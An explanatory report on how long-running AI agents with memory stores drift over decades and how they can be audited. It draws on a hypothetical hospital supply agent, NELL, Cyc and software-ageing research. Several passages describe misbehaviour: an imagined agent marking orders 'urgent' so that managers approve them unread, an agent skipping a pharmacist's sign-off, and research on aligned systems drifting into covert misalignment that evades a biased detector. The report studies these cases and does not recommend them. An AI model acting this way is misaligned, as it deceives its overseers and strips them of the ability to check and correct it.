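# AI systems that run for decades: how their behaviour drifts and how it can be audited

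## What a system that has run for twenty years would consist of

A long-running AI system stays in service for years and carries information from its earlier work into its later work. Today's systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. Other software gives the model a memory and lets it act, such as by sending an order, editing a file or searching a database. Engineers call the combination an agent.

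Running an agent for decades creates two problems. Its behaviour may drift, meaning that it changes in ways nobody decided on. Someone may also have to audit it later to establish how it behaves now, how that differs from before, and what caused the difference.

Direct evidence on either problem covers only a short time. The history of ChatGPT's memory in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) starts in April 2024, so the feature's earliest users have had it for about two and a half years. There is no twenty-year-old agent to examine, so this section uses an imagined, ordinary one.

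### The parts of a hospital's supply assistant

Suppose a hospital opens in 2026 and hands its supply chain to an AI agent on the first day. The agent monitors stock levels, forecasts what the wards will use, places orders, follows up on late deliveries and answers questions from ward managers. In 2046 it is still running, and it has five parts.

| Part | In the hospital | Who or what changes it |
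|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model that training sets and that fix how it responds to a given input | Engineers, when they swap in a newer model |
| Instructions | Standing text that the model reads in every session: spending limits, who must approve a substitute drug | Engineers and hospital managers |
| Tools | The ordering system, the stock database, e-mail | Engineers, and the firms that supply those systems |
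| Harness | The program that passes text to the model, runs the tools and connects the memory | Engineers |
| Memory store | Notes on suppliers, wards and past shortages | The agent, in daily use |

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells agents with almost this division. Its *Define your agent* describes an agent as a versioned configuration that bundles the model, the standing instructions, the tools and a few other components. The memory store is separate. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that, by default, whatever an agent builds up during a session (one continuous stretch of interaction) is lost when the session ends, except for what it has written to a store. The store is a folder of text documents, which the agent reads and edits like any other files.

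The parts of the system that use changes and the parts that engineers change overlap. Engineers can correct the store by hand or fill it before the first session, and software can rewrite it wholesale. When an agent makes notes one at a time, duplicates, contradictions and stale entries accumulate. To address this, Anthropic announced a background job called dreaming in May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes an existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The old store is unchanged, so an engineer can compare the two and discard the new one. ChatGPT has had a process of the same name since April 2025. It draws on many past conversations and can remember things without the user asking it to.

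The hospital's agent would hold more than notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting state. (The paper calls an agent "always-on" if its state persists, even if the machine doesn't run every second.) The survey also lists ledgers of open tasks, permissions, credentials, commitments to outsiders, audit records, and triggers that tell an agent when to act unprompted. For the hospital, these would include unfilled orders, authority to spend up to some limit, a password for a supplier's website, a promise to take 400 boxes a month, and a rule to reorder saline when nine days' supply is left.

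Ding and colleagues describe every such item along six axes. The purpose of these axes is easiest to see with an example, such as this note from an outbreak in 2029: "Ward 6 may order gloves without sign-off."

- Authority: what allows this note to influence an order at all?
- Scope: does it cover only ward 6, only gloves, only the outbreak?
- Mutability: can anyone revise it, or let it lapse?
- Provenance: which message from which manager produced it, and how many summaries has it passed through since?
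- Recoverability: if it was wrong, can the hospital undo both the note and the decisions that rested on it?
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, or a permission on which the agent may simply act?

By 2046 the manager has retired and ward 6 may be an outpatient clinic, but the note can still release an order. Ding and colleagues' corpus contains more work on accumulating and retrieving this kind of stored state than on governing it, recovering from it or giving it up.

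For now, a hospital like the imagined one, whose assistant handled patient records, would get less memory from these products than an ordinary user does. Anthropic lists its managed agents as not eligible for use under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer form of memory is off by default in the healthcare version.

### Where the learning happens

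Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, classify systems by which part of the system changes with experience. They distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning, which is learning that continues after release.

A frozen system learns nothing in use. If a user asks it the same question in 2026 and in 2046, each possible answer has the same probability both times, though the answers themselves may differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A system that learns within a session uses what came earlier in that session. If a buyer mentions at nine o'clock that a lorry has broken down, the assistant allows for it at ten, but the next session starts without the information. A system that learns through a store writes the breakdown into its notes and can find it again years later, though its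 weights never change. In a system that learns through its weights, experience alters the numbers inside the model, or the architecture of the agent. A single system can combine these kinds of learning.

Learning within a session and learning through a store are already in wide use, but learning through the weights is still mostly research. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it as some way off for the most advanced models. The paper also points out that somebody can delete a harmful stored document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The contrast is fair, but deleting something from a store can be harder than it suggests. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came out of it, and OpenAI tells users who want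 to remove a fact to look for it in the summary, the saved memories, the archived chats, the files and the connected apps.

The notation that Pacchiardi and colleagues use for all this is simple and worth having. Call the input *x*: a ward manager's request, say. Call the internal state *z*: everything inside the system that can affect its answer, including the notes, the text of the current session and the weights. The system's output *y* is then a draw from a probability distribution that depends on both,

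*y* ~ *p*( · | *z*, *x* ).

After each exchange, an update rule takes the old *z*, the input, the output and any feedback, and produces a new *z*. In a frozen system, *z* never changes. Any other system can process the same *x* with a different *z* from one day to the next, and two hospitals that start with identical assistants will end up with different ones.

The outputs also shape later inputs. If the assistant moves its orders from supplier A to supplier B, it collects a long record of B's deliveries but no new data on A's. Its assessment of A then rests on old data that is never updated. Pacchiardi and colleagues list such feedback as one reason it may be hard to predict how a learning system will change, and argue that evaluators should track the changes over time instead of testing once at release.

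Nobody can compare two values of *z* by looking at them, since *z* may contain billions of numbers. The paper therefore uses a shorter description, the behavioural profile, which covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Stored facts and affordances (the tools and permissions available) are separate from the profile because they affect particular situations, not behaviour in general. The distinction matters because identical drug orders can have different causes that need different repairs. If the assistant has stopped asking a pharmacist before it substitutes one drug for another, it may have become more willing to act alone, it may hold a note that the pharmacist approved this substitute in 2034, or an engineer may have widened its permissions.

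One thing is missing from this scheme for present purposes. The authors leave new model releases out of continual learning, because their subject is adaptation that happens without anybody's intervention. Over twenty years both kinds of change occur, and they interact. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, make this visible in an equation for the memory alone:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*( *M*ₜ, *H*ₜ ; *θ* ).

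The next state of the memory *M* depends on its present state, the latest session's dialogue *H*, and a writing procedure *U*, whose settings *θ* include the language model that writes the notes. An engineer who installs a new model in 2035 therefore changes how the assistant answers that day and what it writes down, which affects the information available to it in 2045.

### Four reasons why behaviour can seem to drift

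Suppose an auditor finds that in 2041 the assistant orders twice as many surgical masks per patient as it did in 2031. The assistant may have drifted, but there are at least three other possible explanations, and none of them is about the assistant.

The world may have changed. For example, the hospital may need twice as many masks because a new respiratory virus is circulating. The requests may have changed. The hospital may have opened a transplant unit, whose staff ask for more masks than other staff do, while the assistant treats each request as it would have in 2031. The system may have changed, through its notes, its weights or a component the engineers replaced. Or the measure may have changed. In 2036 the hospital stopped counting day patients, so the number of masks ordered per patient rose even though the total number ordered did not.

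In this notation, a change in requests is a change in which *x* arrive, and a change in the system is a change in *z* or in the rule that updates it. A change in the world alters which *y* would be correct, and a change of yardstick alters the score that a given *y* receives. Several of these can happen in the same year. To separate their effects, the auditor has to hold some of them fixed, for instance by putting the requests of 2031 to the system of 2041 or scoring the orders of 2031 by the rules of 2041. The auditor can do this only if somebody kept the requests and the orders.

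A system that behaves steadily can also be faulty, because the information it has stored can go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore and asks for a dinner recommendation. If the assistant's memory isn't updated when the trip ends, it keeps recommending restaurants in Singapore. The newer version of ChatGPT's memory is meant to revise "You're going to Singapore in July" into a statement about the past once July is over.

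So some change is wanted, and calling a change drift requires a standard to judge it by. If the assistant learns that a supplier delivers late around public holidays and starts to order a week earlier, that is a change the hospital wants. Suppose it also learns that managers approve orders marked "urgent" without reading them, and it marks more and more orders that way. The assistant learned both habits from experience of what gets supplies onto the shelf. An auditor could tell them apart by checking orders against a written rule about when an order counts as urgent, but not by inspecting the learning mechanism.

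The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imagined coding assistant whose weights update on users' reactions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Each step is a reasonable inference from experience, and no one attacks the system or chooses the result. The example shows how ordinary use could cause unwanted drift, but because it is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how often this happens.

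An audit then has to establish what has changed, since when, why, and whether it matters. Establishing what has changed requires material from at least two dates, and establishing when it changed requires a dated history. Anthropic's memory store saves a new version of a note at every change. However, a customer can scrub the content of an old version, leaving only the record of who changed what and when, and Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of notes still in use. A customer who wants a longer history has to export it. A hospital that relied on the default and noticed a change after a year might find that the relevant history had been deleted.

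Finding out why the system's behaviour changed is harder. The log described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* shows a developer which agent and session a memory came from, but not whether the memory affected a given order. ChatGPT can list the chats and files that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor. Whether a change matters depends on the standard used to judge it. The hospital will probably have rewritten that standard over twenty years, so an auditor should say which year's version is in use.

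### The distance between twenty years and any test

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we assume the assistant handles an average of 50 tokens a second, it processes about 32 billion tokens in twenty years, which is about 631 million seconds.

AgingBench, a set of tests built by Zhu and colleagues, measures how well an agent's memory holds up over many sessions. Its longest timelines contain 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens, roughly 70,000 times fewer tokens than the hospital's assistant would process in twenty years. At 50 tokens a second, the assistant would get through one of these timelines in just under two and a half hours.

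The figure of 70,000 needs caution because it depends on how much the system is used and what is counted. An assistant that worked for one hour a day at the same speed would handle about 1.3 billion tokens in twenty years, still 3,000 times the longest test. The gap is much smaller in sessions, since one a day makes 7,305, about 37 times as many as AgingBench has. The relevant count depends on what causes drift. If old notes get lost among similar ones, volume should matter most. If details disappear each time software condenses the notes, the number of rewrites should matter, and the number of tokens is almost irrelevant.

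Current products give a rough idea of how many rewrites there might be. A single dream accepts at most 100 sessions, so the hospital would need at least 74 dreams to take in 7,305 sessions once each. If it used each new store as the starting point for the next dream, a fact from the first week would have to survive all 74. The hospital could put off dreaming by letting memories accumulate. One of Anthropic's stores holds 10,000 memories, which is less than three years' worth at ten new ones a day. A session can have eight stores attached, which would last almost 22 years, but the agent would end up searching through two decades of untidied notes.

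### Whether it would still be the same system

There may not be one assistant whose history an auditor could follow, though all of this assumes there is. Anthropic's dreaming feature alone currently runs on ten different models, and the company's managed agents accept only Claude 4.5 and later models. If the hospital changed models once a year, its assistant would have run on about twenty models by 2046.

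Having the same weights therefore fails as a criterion for being the same system once the model is first replaced. It also fails for a system that learns by updating its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights of such a system shift slightly all the time, with no natural boundary between versions, so it is unclear whether the model becomes a new one after a million interactions or after ten million. This is a problem for current methods. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at the 2025 CoLLAS conference, notes that many of them assume a single static base model.

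The store is a better candidate because it can pass from one model to the next, though it may not pass intact. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through a run, facts disappeared from some of the stores that the model keeps rewriting, while stores that it only searches were almost unaffected. After enough rewriting, a store may contain none of its original sentences.

That leaves the role, meaning the same job, name and supplier accounts. The role alone is not enough to make it the same system. If the hospital bought a competitor's product in 2040 and gave it the old name and an empty store, few people would call it the assistant that had been there since 2026. Over twenty years, the most that "the same system" can reasonably mean is probably the same role together with an unbroken line of stores, each derived from the one before.

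A hospital that wants to know whether its supply decisions have become riskier can compare its decisions from 2046 with those from 2026, regardless of how many times the model was replaced. Explaining a particular order from 2033 requires both the notes and the model that used them, because a different model might have ordered something else from the same notes. If the vendor has withdrawn that model, the hospital may no longer have access to it, even if it still has every note.

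## What software and learning programs that ran for many years show

The closest precedent for the hospital's assistant is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read web pages for more than eight years. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Mitchell, built it, and *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014) dates its start to 12 January 2010. Each day NELL was supposed to extract more facts from the web and get better at extracting them. It stored the facts in a database, whose entries the researchers called beliefs, and trained itself on those entries, so it learned from its own past output.

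Three other precedents cover parts of the problem that NELL does not. Cyc is a store of knowledge that people have maintained by hand since 1984. The long record of ordinary software shows how engineers' changes affect a system. Predictive models in hospitals and businesses show what happens when a system stays the same while the world changes.

### How NELL learned

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the early version. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then went round a loop about once a day:

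1. Its components searched for new facts, using the existing beliefs as a guide. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X" and looked for them in 2 billion sentences. Another found web lists that contained known examples and took the remaining entries. A third judged words by their form, including capital letters and endings. After every ten rounds, a fourth component worked out rules (an athlete who plays for a team belongs to that team's league), which a person approved or rejected.
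2. Each component attached a probability to the facts it proposed.
3. A program called the knowledge integrator promoted a proposal to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. It turned down proposals that broke a constraint, for example by putting something in two categories that exclude each other.
4. The components retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, and the loop began again.

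The phrase-learning component gave a proposed fact a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of accepted phrases that pointed to it. Three phrases gave 0.875, which was too low for promotion on that component's evidence alone. Four gave 0.94, which was enough. The formula ignored how reliable each phrase was, so four unreliable phrases also gave 0.94. In this version, the integrator also never demoted a belief after promoting it.

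### How one wrong belief produced others

Carlson and colleagues traced NELL's best-known mistake to the word "cookies", which NELL had correctly stored as a baked good. The phrase-learning component found "cookies" in sentences about web browsers and treated "X are enabled in" as a sign that X was a baked good. It then used that phrase to find "persistent cookies", files that websites leave on a computer. The component that classified phrases by their form gave any phrase ending in "cookies" a high probability of being a baked good. Because both components supported that classification, the integrator stored "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

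The design depended on the components making different mistakes. If two components each err 10% of the time, independently, both will be wrong at once only 1% of the time. Here the errors weren't independent, because both components had learned from the same entry.

NELL's misclassification of Internet cookies as baked goods then led to other errors, according to a New York Times article that the blog Moral Machines (2010) reposted. NELL had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it classified files as probable baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". He corrected the entry for Internet cookies and restarted NELL's learning of the baked goods category.

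To measure how common errors were, Carlson and colleagues had people check samples of the beliefs that NELL added during its first 67 days.

| Rounds of the loop | Beliefs added | Correct overall | Correct for card games | Correct for record labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 40% | 100% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 20% | 100% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 0% | 100% |

The overall figures rest on 100 beliefs per period, which leaves a margin of up to about ten percentage points either way, and the category figures rest on 25. The overall fall is too large to be chance, and it varies widely between categories. Casino spam had flooded the card-game category with entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The category grew faster as it got worse, with NELL adding 584 card games in the first period and 2,472 in the last. Someone monitoring only the number of new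 beliefs would have thought the category was doing well.

NELL's precision fell from 90% to 57% for two reasons, according to Carlson and colleagues. Mistakes led NELL to learn further mistakes, and the easy facts ran out, so later rounds needed better methods to reach the same precision. Because Carlson and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributed, the fall can't be treated as a measure of drift alone.

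### What human correction achieved

After the cookie episode, the researchers began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct, according to *NELL*, a Carnegie Mellon University news feature from autumn 2010. In October 2010, the New York Times' *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* put NELL's accuracy at an estimated 87% over 390,000 facts. The estimate for the first 67 days as a whole was 74%. This small amount of correction seems to have improved accuracy a lot, although the two estimates may not be strictly comparable.

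*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives the longer record, and it shows that people corrected only a small fraction of what NELL learned. They sent the program 85,088 corrections over its first 802 rounds, or 1,467 a month. By July 2017 its database held about 117 million beliefs, so it had grown by an average of 1.3 million a month. Only about 3% of these beliefs were held with high confidence, but even those had accumulated at roughly 42,000 a month.

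The effect of the corrections may also have been temporary. NELL received a large burst of them between rounds 100 and 177. Its most confident predictions were relatively accurate at round 166 but less accurate in the versions the team tested from rounds 261 to 731. The researchers thought the burst probably explained the early peak.

Over the whole period, though, NELL improved. Mitchell and colleagues compared versions from 12 dates between 2010 and November 2016. The database fully determined NELL's state, so they could recreate each version by retraining the program on the database saved at that date. They judged about 11,000 of the resulting predictions by hand, leaving out anything on which people had given feedback so that NELL could not score well by repeating corrections. *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final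 report to the project's funders, gives a rise in mean average precision from 0.30 to 0.55. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct answers are nearer the top of a ranked list.

These figures can't be combined with the percentages from 2010, because they measure something different. Not all the improvement came from learning, since the researchers also added components over the years and enlarged the list of categories from 123 to 293. The test changed slightly too. The researchers tested most versions on the web as it stood in November 2014, but the last two on the web of 2015 and 2016.

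Some errors persisted despite all this. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams with high confidence. It had no easy way to detect the mistake.

### Whether NELL could have checked itself

The team did devise a way to estimate accuracy without human judges. Suppose two components sort phrases into "city" and "not a city", with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their rate of agreement is

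*a*₁₂ = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂.

Adding a third component gives three pairwise rates of agreement and three unknown error rates. If each component does better than chance, anyone can calculate the error rates from the agreement rates without knowing any correct answers. The researchers later relaxed the assumption that the components err independently, and in a test on 15 categories their estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than 0.01 on average.

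The method is weakest against errors like the cookie one. If three components are each wrong 10% of the time, always about the same phrases, they agree on everything and the equations give an error rate of zero. Relaxing the assumption helps when errors partly overlap, but agreement cannot expose a mistake that every component shares. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, in general, a learning agent can at best detect that it is internally consistent, not that it is correct. This is a strong reason to keep some source of correct answers outside a system that is meant to run for decades.

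The team had not built the method into NELL when the 2018 article appeared. NELL had so little ability to monitor its own progress that it spent a year searching for new countries after finding nearly all of them.

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell and Talukdar, 2019) gives September 2018 as the end of NELL's run. Why it ended is unclear. The research contract behind the final report had expired in April 2017, but NELL ran for another 17 months. In February and March 2019, users of the project's mailing list, *NELL*, reported that the project's server was unreachable. The database that would have let an outsider examine eight years of learning was therefore offline, at least for a time.

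### Cyc: knowledge kept by hand

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff wrote its contents by hand, in formal logic, so it could not teach itself errors such as that files are baked goods. In *CYC* (1995), Lenat put the effort at about 100 person-years for roughly a million axioms, or 10,000 per person per year. At that rate, one person would need 24 years to write as many entries as NELL collected in 67 days, though about a quarter of NELL's were wrong. Lenat's figure doesn't separate new entries from repairs to old ones, so it doesn't show how much work maintenance alone took.

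Cyc's builders gave up trying to keep a million statements consistent with one another and divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories. A statement holds only in its own microtheory and in any that inherit from it. For example, one microtheory can contain the statement that Dracula is a vampire, and another the statement that there are no vampires. Answering a question within one of them doesn't use statements from the other.

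The hospital's note from 2029, which let ward 6 order gloves without sign-off, would be much safer in a microtheory for that year's outbreak, because the assistant would never use it for orders placed in normal times. This works only if someone files the note correctly and decides when the outbreak is over. Trained staff made these decisions for Cyc, but the hospital's assistant would make most of them itself.

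### Ordinary software: Lehman's laws and Parnas on ageing

Software also changes because engineers keep working on it. Manny Lehman, a computer scientist, began studying this with release data from IBM's OS/360 operating system, and by 1996 he had formulated eight laws of software evolution. They apply to what he called E-type systems, which are programs that people use in the real world, such as payroll systems, and that become part of the situation they have to deal with. The category excludes programs that only have to satisfy a fixed mathematical specification.

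| Law | What it states about E-type systems |
|---|---|
| Continuing change | People must continually adapt the system, or it becomes progressively less satisfactory |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity increases as the system evolves, unless people work to maintain or reduce it |
| Self-regulation | The process of evolution regulates itself, with measures of product and process close to a normal distribution |
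| Conservation of organisational stability | The average effective rate of work on the system stays constant over its lifetime |
| Conservation of familiarity | Average growth per release stays constant, because developers and users must keep their mastery of the system |
| Continuing growth | Functions must continually increase to keep users satisfied |
| Declining quality | Quality appears to decline unless people rigorously maintain the system and adapt it to its changing environment |
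| Feedback system | Evolution is a feedback process with many levels, loops and participants, and improving it requires treating it as one |

The evidence for these laws is mixed. Eick and colleagues, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001), searched more than fifteen years of change records from a telephone switching system for signs that the code had become harder to change. They called their evidence mixed but on the whole persuasive. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), found that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was growing at an increasing rate, which is hard to reconcile with a constant growth rate. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux kernel as a case study in software evolution* (2010), examined 810 versions of the kernel from 14 years. Their data supported several laws, mainly those about growth and the stability of the process. However, the average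 complexity of a function fell, mostly because programmers had added many small functions.

That last result is consistent with the law of increasing complexity, which makes an exception for systems whose engineers work to limit complexity. The exception makes the law hard to test, since a defender can attribute any fall in complexity to good maintenance. The law can still inform the hospital's budget, which over twenty years should include money for work that adds no features.

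In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas separated two causes of decline. The first, "lack of movement", occurs when owners fail to modify a program as needs change, and users become dissatisfied although it does exactly what it did before. The second, "ignorant surgery", occurs when people who don't understand the original design make changes that conflict with it. After enough of these changes, a maintainer has to know both the original rules and all the exceptions, and eventually nobody does. Parnas thought that owners could slow ageing and reverse some of its damage but couldn't prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson has since argued that all complex software rots.

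An agent with a memory store is vulnerable to both problems. Its instructions can stay the same while the hospital changes, and its notes are constantly edited by a language model that may never have had access to the reasons behind them.

### Predictive models in a changing world

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as a patient's risk of kidney injury, from recorded data. Engineers usually leave the model unchanged between trainings, so any loss of accuracy in that time comes from changes outside the model. Specialists distinguish two main causes. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), such as when patients are older than before. Concept drift is a change in the distribution of true outcomes for a given input, *P*(*o* | *x*), such as when a new treatment makes a certain blood result less dangerous.

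The broadest comparison, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022), tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Performance deteriorated with time since training in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. Two models trained on the same data could age differently, so changes in the world can't fully explain the deterioration. The abrupt failures matter most for auditing, because several years of good performance are weak evidence that the next year will be good.

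Whether anyone notices drift can depend on what they measure. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) describes seven models built from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested on each of the next nine years, an unusually long follow-up for a clinical study. The models continued to rank patients from low to high risk as well as before, but all seven increasingly overstated the risk itself. This would not have mattered to a hospital that used them only to decide whom to examine first, but a hospital that treated everybody above a fixed risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily. The researchers strongly linked the overstatement to a change in the rate of kidney injury.

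*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. It found that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. The model's score can stay stable even when the patient population is very different.

### Why these precedents may be too reassuring

None of these systems was a general agent. NELL classified phrases but did not place orders, Cyc got its knowledge from its staff, and the predictive models did not learn in use. The hospital's assistant would be subject to all the sources of change at once, and its actions would also affect the data it later received. A modern language model would be unlikely to classify browser cookies as baked goods, so NELL's particular errors are a poor guide to what would go wrong. How those errors spread is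 more relevant, because an agent that rereads its own notes also treats its past output as evidence.

The surviving cases probably also make long operation look easier than it is, because people study old systems that somebody thought worth keeping, and projects that failed early are mostly missing from the record. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues could point to almost no working systems that had learned over a prolonged period. They mention Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's that invented its own concepts. Lenat never ran it for a sustained period because he concluded that it would soon stop improving, so there is no long record of its stagnation.

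A system's long use is also weak evidence that it works correctly. Owners may keep a faulty system because replacing it is expensive or because they don't accept that it is faulty. For years, the British Post Office did not accept that its Horizon accounting software was faulty. NELL's errors are known because university researchers looked for them and wanted to publish what they found. A hospital would have less reason to look for errors in its supply system as long as supplies kept arriving.

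## Theoretical arguments that behaviour will drift, and that it can be held stable

There is no twenty-year record, so a prediction about the hospital's assistant has to rest partly on argument. People who expect drift mostly argue that changes too small to notice add up. The case for stability usually starts from the fact that engineers can copy and restore software, which nobody can do with an employee.

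### Small losses that compound

The simplest argument for drift needs only multiplication:

1. Software rewrites the agent's memory store every night.
2. Each rewrite keeps any given fact with the same probability *p*, independently of other facts and other nights.
3. A fact that disappears does not come back.
4. Therefore, the probability that a fact survives *n* nights is *p*ⁿ.

Twenty years contain about 7,300 nights. If the software keeps a fraction *p* = 0.999 of its facts each night, about 0.07% of the original facts survive (0.999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007). If *p* is 0.9999, about 48% survive. A month-long trial would hardly separate these two cases, because the stores would still hold 97.0% and 99.7% of their facts. To keep 90% for twenty years, the software could lose no more than one fact in about 69,000 each night.

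A hospital that ran only the minimum of 74 dreams, instead of rewriting the store every night, would keep 93% of its facts at *p* = 0.999. But each dream would have to condense a hundred sessions, so *p* would probably be lower, and at *p* = 0.99 the hospital would be back to keeping 48%. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), however, a memory that a model updated after every problem worked less well than one it wrote in a single pass.

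Independence is the least realistic assumption in the argument, partly because facts differ in how much use they get. *Use and Disuse* (2026) followed the memories of an agent doing simulated household tasks. A note on how to use a desk lamp was confirmed repeatedly and persisted, while the details of one errand with a remote control disappeared. Suppose that a tenth of the hospital's facts never disappear because the assistant uses them constantly, and that each of the others has a 1 in 900 chance of disappearing every night. The average chance of surviving the first night is still 0.999, but 10% of the facts survive twenty years instead of 0.07%. They are unlikely to include the reason a manager granted an exception in 2029, which is the sort of fact an auditor would want.

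Facts also disappear together. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tracked ten facts through a coding agent's repeated summaries. After the facts had dropped out, one of the agent's own searches happened to bring up the text that contained them. All ten appeared in the next two summaries and then disappeared again. This dependence doesn't change the average number of facts kept, but it makes that average much less useful. With 1,000 facts and *p* = 0.9999, independent losses would almost always leave between 450 and 515 facts. If the facts were all kept or all lost together, the hospital would have a 48% chance of keeping all of them and a 52% chance of keeping none.

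The same episode shows that lost facts can be recovered if the original text still exists. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that overwrote its working memory with summaries recalled between 33% and 56% of the test facts, while one that could retrieve what it had dropped stayed near 95% however often it condensed its memory. So the multiplication applies to memory that software overwrites, and a hospital can avoid much of the loss by keeping the originals searchable.

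It can't avoid all of the damage that way, because a fact may survive in the wrong form. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeated rewriting changed when events were said to have happened and whether they were described as planned or completed. "The supplier may close its factory" could become "the supplier has closed its factory", and the calculation above would count that fact as kept.

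Forgetting counts as drift only if the agent's behaviour depends on what it forgot. Rewriting the assistant's notes each night could remove the rule about asking a pharmacist if the assistant learned it only from experience, but not if the rule is in its standing instructions.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend and doesn't pursue conflicting goals of its own. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, such as training steps or additions to a long-term memory. The paper assumes that developers keep selecting for alignment, but with fixed and unreliable measures.

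They compare alignment to the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. Heat spreads out because there are many more ways for it to be scattered than concentrated, and a burner can keep the pot warm only while the gas lasts. Alignment may likewise be a special state that random changes tend to destroy, and developers' corrections may stop working if the system ends up in a gap in their measures. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety rules inevitably decline in societies of agents that receive no outside feedback. The hospital's assistant does receive feedback, since wards complain when gloves don't arrive, but nobody on the ward would notice that it had skipped the pharmacist.

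There is an obvious problem with the analogy, and Clymer and colleagues raise it themselves. A system that is misaligned and conceals it is in a special state too, because it has to keep passing every test. Why would random changes lead from alignment to concealed misalignment and not the other way? They answer with a counting argument:

1. Among the settings of the weights that score well in training, far more belong to covertly misaligned systems than to aligned ones.
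2. Paths of well-scoring settings connect the two groups, so training doesn't block the way between them.
3. After many training steps, a system is more likely to be in a larger region than in a smaller one, wherever it started.
4. Therefore, an aligned system will probably end up covertly misaligned.

Suppose the covertly misaligned region were 99 times as large as the aligned one. A system that wandered at random through both would, in the long run, spend 1% of its time aligned. But if the only connection between the regions is narrow, the system might not find it in twenty years or even two thousand, so the argument can't be used to predict when an aligned system would become misaligned. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of the argument's premises. The argument also concerns weights, whereas the hospital's assistant would probably learn through notes. They think it applies to other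 kinds of selection too, but applying it to notes would require counting the possible sets of notes, and nobody knows what proportion would be aligned.

### How fast the drift would be

To study how quickly behaviour drifts, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent was either detectable or undetectable, and had a fixed chance of becoming misaligned at any step. At every step, developers removed the misaligned agents they could detect. New aligned agents replaced them and took their traits from those present in the population.

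The aligned share fell slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents most prone to drift did so early. After 100 steps, most of those left take more than 100 steps to drift. If the typical time to drift among the agents left at step *t* is proportional to *t*, the share that drifts at that step is proportional to 1/*t*, and adding up 1/*t* over all the steps gives roughly ln *t*. With one step a day, the population would lose as much alignment between day 10 and day 100 as between day 100 and day 1,000. It would lose slightly less over the remaining seventeen years of a twenty-year run.

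The simulation assumes that an undetectable misaligned agent never becomes aligned again and that nobody removes it, so the aligned share can only fall. The simulation estimates how fast it falls, which depends heavily on the starting mix of agents. In the slow run, many agents had almost no tendency to drift. When Clymer and colleagues changed that distribution, more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off, and nobody knows which distribution real agents have.

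Their other model follows a single system during training. Its four adjustable numbers are capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures alignment. The detector's reading is alignment plus bias, multiplied by some noise and capped at 1. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, and occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

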